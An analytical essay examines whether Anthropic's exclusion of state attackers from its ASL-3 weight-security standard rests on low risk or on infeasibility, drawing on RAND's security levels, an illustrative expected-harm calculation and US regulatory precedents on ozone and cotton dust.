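# Risk and feasibility as reasons for excluding state attackers from AI weight security

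## Which attackers the standard covers and which it leaves out

AI weight security is the protection of trained AI models against theft. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards. Several AI developers have published policies that promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, made such a promise for models that might help people build biological weapons. The promise covers theft by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but it does not cover theft by a government that targets Anthropic in particular. "Non-state scope" is a convenient name for this limit, though not a perfectly accurate one.

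### What a thief gets

Producing the weights is the expensive part of building an AI model. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid these costs, but to use a stolen model they need computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. They also need the model's architecture, the arrangement into which the weights fit, though they may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

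Most of the safeguards on a dangerous model are separate from its weights. When a customer uses Claude, programs called classifiers check the inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related answers. Other software searches past conversations for abuse, and staff can fix a weakness once somebody reports it. A thief who runs the copied model on other hardware avoids all of these safeguards. One safeguard is in the weights themselves, because the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. But Anthropic accepts in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that a little further training would probably remove such habits easily.

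Stealing a model also gives thieves more time to use it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's talks with biosecurity specialists pointed to long projects with many steps that can fail, in which a model would help mainly through repeated exchanges. Thieves can have as many exchanges with a stolen copy as they like, and the developer cannot take it back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

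### How a capability threshold triggers protection

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The May 2025 version bases a model's required protection on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that signal a meaningful rise in risk if existing safeguards stay the same. Each threshold has its own required safeguards, which Anthropic groups into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A level can include a Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by people who reach the model through Anthropic's services, and a Security Standard, which guards against theft of the weights. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, whose Security Standard should stop most opportunistic attackers.

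Anthropic tests a new model without its safety training, on the assumption that somebody may steal it or trick it into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. Unless Anthropic can show that the model falls well short of the threshold, it must act as though the model had reached the threshold, put the stronger safeguards in place, and check in parallel whether the model needs even stronger ones. If Anthropic cannot put the security measures in place at once, it may use stopgaps that give the same assurance. If it cannot do that either, it has to delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the Security Standard is in place.

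Anthropic had committed to meeting every requirement of the Security Standard before continuing its most advanced work. If it couldn't meet the standard, the policy would have required it to stop that work.

Two of the thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

- **CBRN-3:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. This threshold calls for both halves of ASL-3.
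- **CBRN-4:** the model can substantially advance the weapons development of a moderately resourced state program that already has expert teams, for instance by designing new weapons or by greatly lowering technical barriers. Anthropic expected this threshold to call for ASL-4.

CBRN-4 is the newer of the two, added in a March 2025 revision according to the list of policy versions in Anthropic (2026). The company had not yet specified what ASL-4 would contain. But another part of the policy required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and described that standard as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. So Anthropic did plan for state attackers in 2025, but one level up, for models more capable than those that reach CBRN-3.

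Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but kept the ASL-3 measures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving them for models that can help people with basic training make non-novel chemical or biological weapons. Help with novel weapons now has a separate threshold. Anthropic now uses "ASL" as a label for the protections already in use, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for planning future ones.

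### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss how well a developer guards its weights mostly use RAND's vocabulary. For a 2024 report, Sella Nevo and his colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacking operation. For each class they defined a security level (SL) by the operations that a system at that level should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has all the controls of SL3 and more.

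| Level | Operations that the system should stop | Who typically mounts them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks, with moderate effort or no chosen target | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
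| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The world's most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks in question, whereas for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' policies, credits RAND with describing its attackers in numbers but notes that RAND attaches no probability to "likely". Later work still uses the definitions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written in collaboration with AI laboratories and government partners, adopts RAND's top level nearly unchanged. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,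 Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from weights to research know-how and keeps the five classes of attacker.

RAND's classes describe operations, and the names attached to them are only examples, so the table does not rank organisations. The class behind SL2 extends to what one person with broad security skills could do in several weeks with $10,000 and their existing tools, starting with no access to the target. An intelligence service that puts no more effort than this into attacking a company is roughly an SL2 problem for that company, but it becomes an SL5 problem if it makes the company a national priority.

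With that caveat, "non-state" covers the attackers on the scale up to SL3. SL4 names states, which also use other methods. The experts estimate that eight of the 38 ways to get at weights are probably infeasible for every attacker up to SL3 but feasible for those above. A developer that defends only up to SL3 can leave out the measures against those eight.

### The list in the ASL-3 Security Standard

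Anthropic spelled out who is in and who is out in October 2024, in the second version of its policy, and in May 2025 it widened the exclusion of insiders. In the wording of May 2025, the standard has to make the company "highly protected" against theft by the following attackers:

- hacktivists, that is, people who hack for a political cause;
- criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime;
- terrorist organisations;
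- corporate espionage teams;
- the company's own employees, apart from those with access to the systems that process the weights and those whom a state has compromised;
- state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.

The standard excludes state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example through a novel attack chain or by compromising an employee. A novel attack chain is a sequence of intrusion steps built for one target, often using zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The standard also excludes about 10 non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build such chains themselves. The policy's stated reason is that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

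Anthropic usually shortens all this to protection against "non-state" attackers, as it did when it announced the standard. That shorthand is wrong because the standard covers some state activity and leaves out about ten groups that are not states. Whether the standard covers an attacker depends on how the attacker works and what it can spend.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service sends the same infected document to employees of ten thousand technology firms, and somebody at Anthropic opens it. The standard covers that attack, so Anthropic would have fallen short of its own requirement if the attack led to the loss of the weights. The standard does not require Anthropic to stop the same service if it studies the company for a year, finds an unknown flaw in a program that its engineers use, and builds an intrusion around it. RAND similarly distinguishes flaws in widely used software from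 flaws that an attacker seeks out for one victim. Its example of the first is the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Its examples of the second include Operation Aurora, in which targeted phishing (deceptive messages written for chosen recipients) exposed trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies.

The text is less clear about a state that falls between these cases, one that goes after Anthropic deliberately but with ordinary, well-known tools. The exclusion rules this attacker out because it targets Anthropic specifically, but the inclusion might still cover it, since Anthropic there explains "non-targeted" as meaning no novel attack chains. The ambiguity probably matters little for the defences, because controls that stop a skilled criminal gang with well-known tools should also stop a state that uses the same tools. It matters more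 for anyone judging, after a theft, whether Anthropic had kept to its standard. Anthropic's summary in its activation report does not settle the point. It lists "undifferentiated" attacks by state-sponsored groups as covered and "nation-state attackers" as excluded. It also excludes attackers at the level of an advanced persistent threat, the security trade's name for well-resourced intruders who can stay hidden in a network for years.

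The ASL-3 Security Standard is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. Both cover criminal groups, terrorists and industrial spies. The clearest difference is that RAND includes insiders at SL3, while Anthropic covers them only in part. Anthropic does not name a RAND level that ASL-3 should reach, so readers have to infer the match, which is approximate. It cites RAND's report among the guidance it means to align with "where appropriate".

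### May 2025

The ASL-3 Security Standard came into force in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. No earlier model had needed it. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, though it noted some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of these tasks, including some about acquiring viruses, and some outside experts who tested it reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

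Anthropic concluded from this only that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, which was enough under the policy's burden of proof. The company called the step precautionary and kept open the option of returning to ASL-2 if later tests showed the model was safely below the threshold. It also reported, as the policy required, that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. The exclusion of state attackers depends on this second finding, because a model that could substantially help a state weapons program would have needed ASL-4.

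Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. Anyone who wants access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief who had already broken in would need a long time to copy them out and would be more likely to set off an alarm. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had expected the standard to require.

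Such measures make theft harder for every attacker, including states. Anthropic still committed to being highly protected only against the attackers on its list, explaining that a model at this level would add little to what the excluded attackers can already do. A year earlier, in 2024, RAND had given a different reason for not covering the strongest attackers, judging that no developer could reach SL5 yet. Did Anthropic draw the line based on biological risk or on what it thought it could achieve?

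## Two kinds of reason for limiting a safety standard

A safety standard can leave out a danger because the danger is small or because nobody can do much about it. For example, a town may decide not to build a sea wall because floods there are rare and shallow, or because no wall it could build would hold back the sea. The reason matters to residents, who can stay where they are in the first case but should think about moving in the second.

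A limit is risk-based if the people who set it judge the remaining danger small enough to accept. It is feasibility-based if they judge further protection impossible or beyond their means, whatever danger remains. Both reasons can lead to the same limit, so the limit alone does not show which reason they had.

### Risk as a sum over attackers

Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose a developer wants to know how much danger of a mass-casualty attack comes from the theft of its model's weights. For each possible attacker it multiplies three quantities, and then it adds up the results:

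R = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ × Hᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that attacker *i* steals the weights within some period (say, a year), qᵢ is how much the theft raises the probability of a mass-casualty attack, and Hᵢ is the harm such an attack would do.

Only the chance of an attack that the stolen model adds counts toward q. A state with its own weapons program might carry out an attack with or without the model. If the chance is 1% without the model and 1.01% with it, q is 0.01%. This makes q close to uplift, the field's term for the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm that comes from having the model. But q also depends on whether the actor wants to attack anyone, so a state could gain a good deal of ability and still have a low q.

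Excluding an attacker on grounds of risk means claiming that the attacker's term in the sum is small, while excluding one on grounds of feasibility means claiming that the developer cannot make the term any smaller, however large it is. Weight security reduces the term by lowering p, so the feasibility claim is that the developer cannot lower p any further.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the sum works. They leave out H, on the assumption that an attack would do the same harm whoever carried it out.

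| Route to an attack | Chance of theft | Added chance of an attack after theft | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups steal the weights | 10% | 1% | 0.001 |
| A state steals them and gains little | 30% | 0.01% | 0.00003 |
| A state steals them and gains more | 30% | 0.5% | 0.0015 |

In the first two rows, the state is three times as likely to succeed as the non-state groups because it has better hackers, but its term is only about a thirtieth of theirs. Even if the state were certain to steal the weights, its term would rise only to 0.0001, a tenth of the non-state term. A developer with these numbers could leave states out on grounds of risk alone, without addressing whether it could stop them.

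If an attack killed a million people, the state's term of 0.00003 would come to 30 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,000 from non-state theft. Somebody still has to decide whether 30 is acceptable. A risk-based limit therefore always includes a judgment about how much danger to tolerate, which no measurement can settle.

Suppose the developer then trains a more capable model that would help even a state program, and q for the state rises to 0.5%. The state's term becomes 0.0015, which is 50% larger than the non-state term. If the developer keeps its old line, it guards against the smaller risk and leaves out the larger one. It can't defend that on grounds of risk unless it disputes the numbers. It can still argue that it has no way to keep the state out, and if that is true, its reason for keeping the line is now feasibility.

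Feasibility usually comes in degrees. The developer may be unable to cut the state's chance of success from 30% to 1% but able, at great expense, to cut it to 20%. It would then be wrong to say that nothing can reduce that chance, though one could still argue that the reduction isn't worth the money. That argument sets a third kind of limit, the cost-benefit limit, under which a standard stops requiring more protection when the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents.

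A cost-benefit limit combines the other two, since it depends on both the danger and the price of security. If an attack would kill a million people, cutting the state's chance of theft by ten percentage points would save 10 expected lives a year when q is 0.01%, and 500 when q is 0.5%. The same security program might therefore be worth its price for a model with the higher q but not for one with the lower.

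Calling a protection "too expensive" can mean that the developer could not pay for it and stay in business, which is a claim about feasibility. It can also mean that the developer could pay but thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Unlike the first claim, this one requires an estimate of the danger.

### When the thief loses the weights

So far the sum assumes that stolen weights stay with whoever stole them. But a state employee could sell them, another group could hack the agency that holds them, or the state could give them to a militia it supports.

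Suppose that when a state steals the weights, they reach non-state groups 5% of the time, and that these groups are then as dangerous as if they had stolen the weights themselves. The indirect term is then 30% × 5% × 1%, or 0.00015, which is five times the direct term of 0.00003 for a state that gains little from the model.

With the leak included, the state's total is 0.00018, still less than a fifth of the non-state term. On these invented numbers, excluding states might still be justified. The two totals would be equal if the leak happened about 32% of the time.

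But the argument for the exclusion has changed, because the claim that states would gain little from the model now covers only a sixth of the state's total. Even if a state gained nothing, the other 0.00015 would remain, because that part depends on how well states guard what they steal. Excluding states on grounds of risk therefore requires showing both that the state would gain little and that it would keep the weights secure, and each claim needs its own evidence.

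The leak also makes defence against states more valuable. Cutting the state's chance of theft by ten percentage points saves 10 expected lives a year by preventing the state's own use of the weights, and another 50 by preventing leaks. A cost-benefit limit that ignored leaks would therefore set the security standard too low.

### Clean air and cotton dust

American regulators have worked with these distinctions for decades because Congress has told different agencies to use different reasons. Two US Supreme Court decisions show how the reasons differ.

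The first case concerned air pollution. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its national limits for ozone and particulate matter, and a group of companies and states sued. The Clean Air Act required the agency to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, read these words as a ban on considering the cost of compliance. The agency had to find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there.

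The companies replied that expensive standards can damage health too, for instance by closing whole industries and impoverishing the workers. Scalia agreed that this was "unquestionably true", but he thought that Congress had known it and had dealt with it elsewhere in the law. The states write the plans for meeting the national limits, and they consider which controls are affordable and technically possible when they do so. The limit stays the same even for a city that cannot yet meet it. Any area that misses the limit goes on a public list of "nonattainment" areas and faces additional restrictions.

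Many economists dislike this arrangement. Resources' *Clean Air*, a magazine article about the ruling, puts their objection as a question about how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear. The objection has some force for ozone in particular because, as the companies pointed out, ozone does some harm at any concentration above zero, so no level is safe. The Supreme Court did not think this made the law unworkable, and it accepted that the agency would have to make judgments of degree. But the agency is in an awkward position, because it must judge how much harm is too much without considering cost.

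The second case was about cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis, known as "brown lung" in its severe forms. By one estimate, at least 35,000 current and retired cotton mill workers, or one in twelve, had the most disabling form. The Occupational Safety and Health Act required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set the standard that best protects workers "to the extent feasible". In 1978 OSHA limited dust in yarn manufacturing to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. A textile workers' union had asked for a limit of 100, and the industry had proposed 500.

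The agency knew that 200 was not safe, since it expected 13% of yarn workers would still have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis. It rejected the union's figure of 100 as beyond the industry's "technological capabilities". It allowed 750 for weaving, partly because it found that dust controls there might not be feasible even if the industry spent enormous sums. The agency stated that these limits were based on feasibility, and they were.

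The industry argued for a cost-benefit limit, which would have required the agency to show a reasonable relationship between the standard's costs and its benefits. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), Justice Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected this argument, citing the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". As he read the law, Congress had already done the balancing by putting workers' health above every other consideration except those that make protection unachievable.

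The agency still had to find that the dust posed a significant risk before it could require anything, and it considered what the industry could achieve only after that finding. Some years later, it relied on risk alone in deciding how strict a limit should be. When OSHA (1985) revised the cotton dust standard, it considered whether plants that process cotton waste needed a lower limit. It found evidence of chronic bronchitis and reduced lung function among the workers, but no byssinosis. It declined to lower the limit because it lacked evidence that doing so would remove or substantially reduce a significant risk.

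OSHA accepted a loose limit for weavers because it doubted that the industry could do better, and left the limit on the same dust unchanged for waste processors because it could not show enough danger. A weaver who read the first explanation would know that the remaining danger might be serious, and might want a respirator or a different job. A waste processor had less reason to worry, provided that OSHA was right about the evidence and honest about its reason. OSHA also announced that its revisions as a whole would save industry $57.3 million in capital spending and $28.9 million a year. These savings show why people scrutinize a regulator's claim about risk when it supports a convenient decision, though they don't show that money decided the limit for waste processors.

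### Policy choices presented as science

In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1995) argued that agencies "exaggerate the contributions made by science" when they set limits for toxic substances. She thought they do this to avoid having to answer for the underlying policy decisions.

They can do it because science answers only some of the questions involved in setting a limit. Suppose an agency wants to know what concentration of a chemical gives one person in a million cancer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in animals is below one in a million, researchers would have to feed the chemical to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Researchers instead give large doses to far fewer animals and use a mathematical curve to estimate the effect of small doses.

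Several curves may be scientifically plausible, and the choice among them can matter more than the data. For the artificial sweetener saccharin, estimates for the same exposure ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million. An official who picks a curve is deciding how cautious to be, but the public sees a number with a long scientific explanation attached. Wagner uses the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science" for such questions, which can be put in scientific terms but can't be answered by scientific methods.

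The probability that a stolen AI model would lead a state to carry out a biological attack is also a question of this kind. No experiment could have produced the 0.01% in the example above. A developer can test what its model knows and ask experts what a state program lacks, but someone still has to judge from that evidence whether the added risk is small.

The charade can occur without dishonesty. In the mildest version, officials hand the whole problem to agency scientists, who fill the gaps with their own values, perhaps without noticing. In another, senior officials see the gaps, choose an answer for political or economic reasons, and publish only the science. Sometimes officials decide first and look for supporting studies afterwards.

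Wagner's best example of deliberate concealment is the ozone limit of 1979. Agency scientists could not agree on a figure, and the defensible options ran from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. White House staff worried about the economy, and health advocates wanted to keep the existing 0.08. The EPA's administrator, Douglas Costle, settled on 0.12. In an interview two years later, he said that people could have argued for any number and that the choice "was a value judgment". But the official explanation in 1979 consisted of some fifteen pages of medical evidence, with four sentences near the end on the economic effects.

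Costle's later candour makes this case unusually strong. Wagner also mentions in the agency's defence that its lawyers may have recommended a purely scientific explanation because the law seemed to allow no other. That is a problem for the arrangement in *Whitman*, because an agency forbidden to consider cost may still consider it and leave it out of the explanation. The companies in that case suspected the EPA of doing this. The Supreme Court replied in a footnote that proof would be grounds for striking down the limits, but not for changing the law.

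Other critics have reached similar conclusions about the limits at issue in *Whitman*. Coglianese and Marchant, in *Shifting Sands*, found that the EPA changed its positions when doing so was apparently expedient. By their account, the agency had tried to justify the 1997 limits by scientific evidence alone. The Center for Progressive Reform's *If Not Science, Then What* partly blames the wording of the law for the same problem. It argues that legal tests such as "unreasonable risk" invite officials to claim that the science left them no choice, and it favors standards based on available technology. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, even Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the chemical industry, called Wagner's article one of the decade's most significant in environmental regulation.

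The idea is difficult to apply to other disputes because Wagner counts as "policy" nearly every decision that does not rest on experimental results, including guesses and unconscious bias. An agency could therefore commit a science charade without considering cost at all, by presenting its own degree of caution as a scientific result. To show that a limit supposedly based on risk was really based on feasibility, a critic has to show both that the evidence on risk ran out and that whoever set the limit then relied on feasibility.

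### How to tell which reason set a limit

One way to tell which reason a developer has is to ask whether its limit would change if protection became cheap. If someone invented an affordable way to keep state hackers out of a company's network, a developer that excluded states only because it could not stop them should then include them, while one that excluded them because they add little risk would not need to. The second developer might still buy the protection, as people buy cheap insurance against unlikely accidents, so the test is most informative when the protection is affordable but not trivially cheap.

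A greater danger also affects the two kinds of exclusion differently. If a new model would give real help to a state weapons program, an exclusion of state attackers based on risk should end. An exclusion based on feasibility would remain, because the greater danger does not make the developer better able to stop a state. The developer might then have other duties, such as not building the model.

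The predictions look like this:

| What supports the limit | Protection becomes cheap | The danger grows |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk only | Stays | Moves |
| Infeasibility only | Moves | Stays |
| Costs greater than benefits | Moves | Moves |
| Low risk and infeasibility, each sufficient alone | Stays | Stays |

The last row covers the case where a state would gain little from stealing a model and nobody could prevent the theft. If protection becomes cheap, the low risk still justifies the limit, and if the danger grows, infeasibility still does, so the limit moves only when both change. A developer in this position could truthfully give either reason, and people could argue at length about which one "really" set the limit without settling it.

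Both questions are hypothetical, and the people best placed to answer them have an interest in the answer. An outsider can instead check the record to see whether the limit has followed risk or feasibility in the past. In 1982, for example, the EPA decided not to regulate formaldehyde, which was then a component of products that made up about 8% of the American economy, and presented the decision as almost purely scientific. In 1984, under a new administrator, it reached the opposite conclusion. According to Wagner, it relied on the same scientific information, and the studies that had appeared in between had weakened the case for regulation. If the limit had followed the evidence of danger, the EPA would not have moved toward regulation.

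Records are rarely this clear in AI, where models become more capable at the same time as attackers and defences improve, so a limit that moves, or fails to move, may be responding to any of these changes. The most useful evidence comes from moments when either risk or feasibility changed and the other did not. It also helps to notice when a developer keeps its limit but changes the reason it gives. If the danger has grown and the developer starts to talk about what is achievable, the limit depends on feasibility from then on. That alone doesn't show that the earlier reason was false, because the developer may have started with two good reasons, as in the last row of the table, and lost one. To show that the earlier reason was a pretext, a critic would need evidence from when the developer first drew the limit, which for Anthropic means its 2024 policy and what the company then believed about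 state attackers.

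## The risk argument in Anthropic's policy, premise by premise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) excludes state attackers because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Anthropic still used this wording in May 2025. The claim is about uplift, so it mainly concerns q in the sum above, the added chance of an attack once a state has the weights. Anthropic did not mention how hard it would be to keep states out.

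### A prediction tied to a test

When Anthropic wrote "should confirm", none of its models needed ASL-3, so it was predicting the result of a test it had not yet run. It would run this test, the follow-up capability assessment, while upgrading a model's protections to ASL-3. The assessment had to show that the model was far enough below the ASL-4 thresholds. If Anthropic could not show this, the model would need ASL-4, and Anthropic could no longer rely on the exclusion.

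Those thresholds did not exist in October 2024. Anthropic wrote that it was still working on them and promised to assess its models against "the forthcoming Capability Thresholds". Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) supplied the missing threshold on March 31, 2025, with CBRN-4, which covers models that help state weapons programs. Anthropic's justification for excluding states therefore depended for five and a half months on a test that nobody could have run. This had no practical effect, because the first model to need ASL-3 came out in May 2025.

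Anthropic also dropped a related promise in March 2025, according to the list of changes in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It had promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It now promised to reconsider all its thresholds at each upgrade, arguing that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. That may be true, but the ASL-3 exclusion works only if somebody has defined what comes after ASL-3.

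### The argument in full

Anthropic never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the policy, it goes like this:

1. The danger from a model at CBRN-3 is that many more people could make weapons.
2. A state that can break into Anthropic would gain little from such a model.
3. A model that did help states would reach CBRN-4, and Anthropic would then have to protect it against states.

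If all of this is true, a developer can leave states out of the standard for models between CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Anthropic did not explain why states would gain little. The obvious explanation is that a state weapons program already employs experts with the knowledge the model would provide.

Anthropic makes the point about numbers in several documents. In 2024 it justified the protections for CBRN-3 by arguing that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. When it widened the exclusion of insiders in 2025, it added that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on most or all topics) than through theft. In a later Risk Report, which assesses the danger from all its current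 models, Anthropic lists seven protections for models at this level. One is weight security, and the other six, including classifiers and a bug bounty, mostly concern people who use the model through the company's own services.

On this view, a state that steals the weights adds at most one to the number of actors who can make such weapons, and none if it could already make them.

### Why the argument looks sincere

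Another row of the same table of thresholds is good evidence that Anthropic meant its risk argument. In the October 2024 document that left states out of ASL-3, the company wrote that it expected a model able to speed up AI research dramatically to need protection from "state-level adversaries". Stopping a state from stealing weights is about equally hard whether the weights help with biology or with AI research, so if difficulty had decided the matter, Anthropic would have had the same reason to leave states out in both cases. The danger differed, because even a great power could benefit from faster AI research.

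CBRN-4, which Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, extended the pattern to weapons. The required security rose with the strength of the attackers the model would help, as it should if the limit is based on risk.

Both promises concerned future models, but under the policy of the time, a company that could not protect a model as required had to stop training models at least as capable. A sceptic can reply that it is easy to promise security that nobody needs yet, and that a developer may hope defences will have improved by the time it has to deliver. Even so, a company that expected never to be able to stop a state would have been unwise to make these promises in writing.

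The claim that states gain little is also plausible. Anthropic measured CBRN-3 by comparing what someone with funding, up to a year and no special expertise could achieve with the model to what the same person could achieve with the online resources of 2023. A model might reach that threshold just by explaining, step by step, things that any trained virologist knows, and a state that employs trained virologists does not need that explanation.

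### Hacking skill and weapons skill

Anthropic chose which attackers to exclude based on their hacking ability, but its reason for excluding them concerns how much a model would help them do harm. For biological weapons, that depends largely on how much biology they know. An attacker can be skilled in either hacking or biology without being skilled in the other.

| | Already able to make biological weapons | Not yet able to |
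|---|---|---|
| **Can mount a novel, targeted attack** | Excluded; would gain little | Excluded; might gain a lot |
| **Cannot** | Covered; would gain little | Covered; might gain a lot |

Anthropic's reason works for attackers who are good at both. It does not work for skilled hackers who lack the biology.

The ten or so excluded non-state groups are the clearest example. Anthropic describes them by their resources and their use of zero-day attacks, which doesn't suggest that they know any virology. A crew of hackers with computer science degrees fits rather well the kind of group described in the definition of CBRN-3. Yet the standard excludes the crew on the grounds that the model would add little to the crew's abilities. Some states have the same profile. A government may have spent twenty years building its hacking units without ever running a biological weapons program.

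Anthropic has some good replies. A state, or a group with a state's backing, can hire biologists, so even without the model it starts from a better position than a student working alone. Few of these attackers also want to start an epidemic. Criminal hackers mostly want money, and a government has to worry about retaliation and about its own population catching the disease. Finally, the excluded attackers are few. If all of them gained the ability to make weapons, the number of actors with that ability might rise by a few dozen, whereas a universal jailbreak could help anybody with an internet connection.

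These replies make the exclusion easier to defend, but they also change the reason for it, because Anthropic wrote about the attackers' *ability* to do harm. If the hackers would gain a lot of ability but have no wish to use it, the exclusion may still be justified on grounds of risk. However, the testing Anthropic planned could not confirm this, because capability assessments don't measure what criminals or governments want.

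The assessment also doesn't show where stolen weights would go next, because the model's test results would be the same whether the thief kept the weights secret or posted them on the internet. A state may pass the weights on or lose them, and on the invented figures in the previous section, this mattered more than the state's own use of them. If the weights became public, the result would be the danger that CBRN-3 describes.

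A smaller mismatch is that Anthropic wrote about the ability to do harm in general, while a follow-up assessment based on thresholds needed to address only the harms that had thresholds. A state could use a capable model for more than making weapons. In 2024 the company was already watching for models that could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, but it had not set a threshold for them, so such an assessment did not have to show that a stolen model would not make a state better at hacking.

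### What Anthropic had to prove about states

Claude Opus 4 received stronger protection because Anthropic could not rule out that it would help novices. As written, the policy required the same caution about states. The follow-up assessment used the same procedures as the main one, so Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far from CBRN-4, and any serious doubt counted against the model. For each threshold, Anthropic also had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely combinations of attacker, route and harm, and had not missed any that carried substantial risk.

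Anthropic did run tests for this purpose. Its *System card* (2025) describes the biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, which included red-teaming for ASL-4, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. The system card of a later model lists three items under ASL-4: an uplift trial in virology and two rounds of red-teaming, one of them with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

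But the tests and the exclusion set different standards. Anthropic excluded states on the grounds that the model would not *meaningfully* increase their ability to do harm. The assessment had to rule out only that the model could *substantially* uplift a state program. Anthropic's May 2025 definition of substantial uplift was demanding, requiring the model to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

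These two standards are far apart. If a stolen model raised a state program's chance of producing a working weapon from 20% to 30%, most people would call that a meaningful increase, though the program would still be far from world-class. Such a model could pass the follow-up assessment, and Anthropic could keep it at ASL-3 and exclude state attackers, even though its stated reason for excluding them would be false. The burden of proof was as strict for states as for novices, but Anthropic had to prove less about states than the exclusion assumed.

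The margin had narrowed by the end of 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi called the decision to keep that model at ASL-3 "non-trivial" and reported that Anthropic was prioritizing its preparations for ASL-4 on CBRN weapons. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy then removed CBRN-4 and the expectation that a model able to help a state program would get ASL-4 protection.

### From CBRN-4 to CB-2

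The policy used to classify the danger by type of attacker and now classifies it by type of weapon. CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, keeps most of the wording of CBRN-3 but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3, on May 26, 2026. Comparing version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, with version 3.4 (2026), from July, shows the change, since version 3.4 keeps the May wording.

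| | CBRN-4 (2025) | CB-2 in April 2026 | CB-2 since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would gain | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| How much help | Substantial uplift | Significant help | Enough to replace scarce experts, so that the team can go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
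| How much harm | No minimum | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Protection Anthropic plans | ASL-4 expected | At least as strong as ASL-3 | At least as strong as ASL-3 |

In 2025, CBRN-4 covered a model that let a state program make known weapons much faster, since it listed the acceleration of existing processes as an example. As of 2026, no threshold for chemical or biological weapons covers this case, because CB-1 is about people with basic training and CB-2 is about novel weapons.

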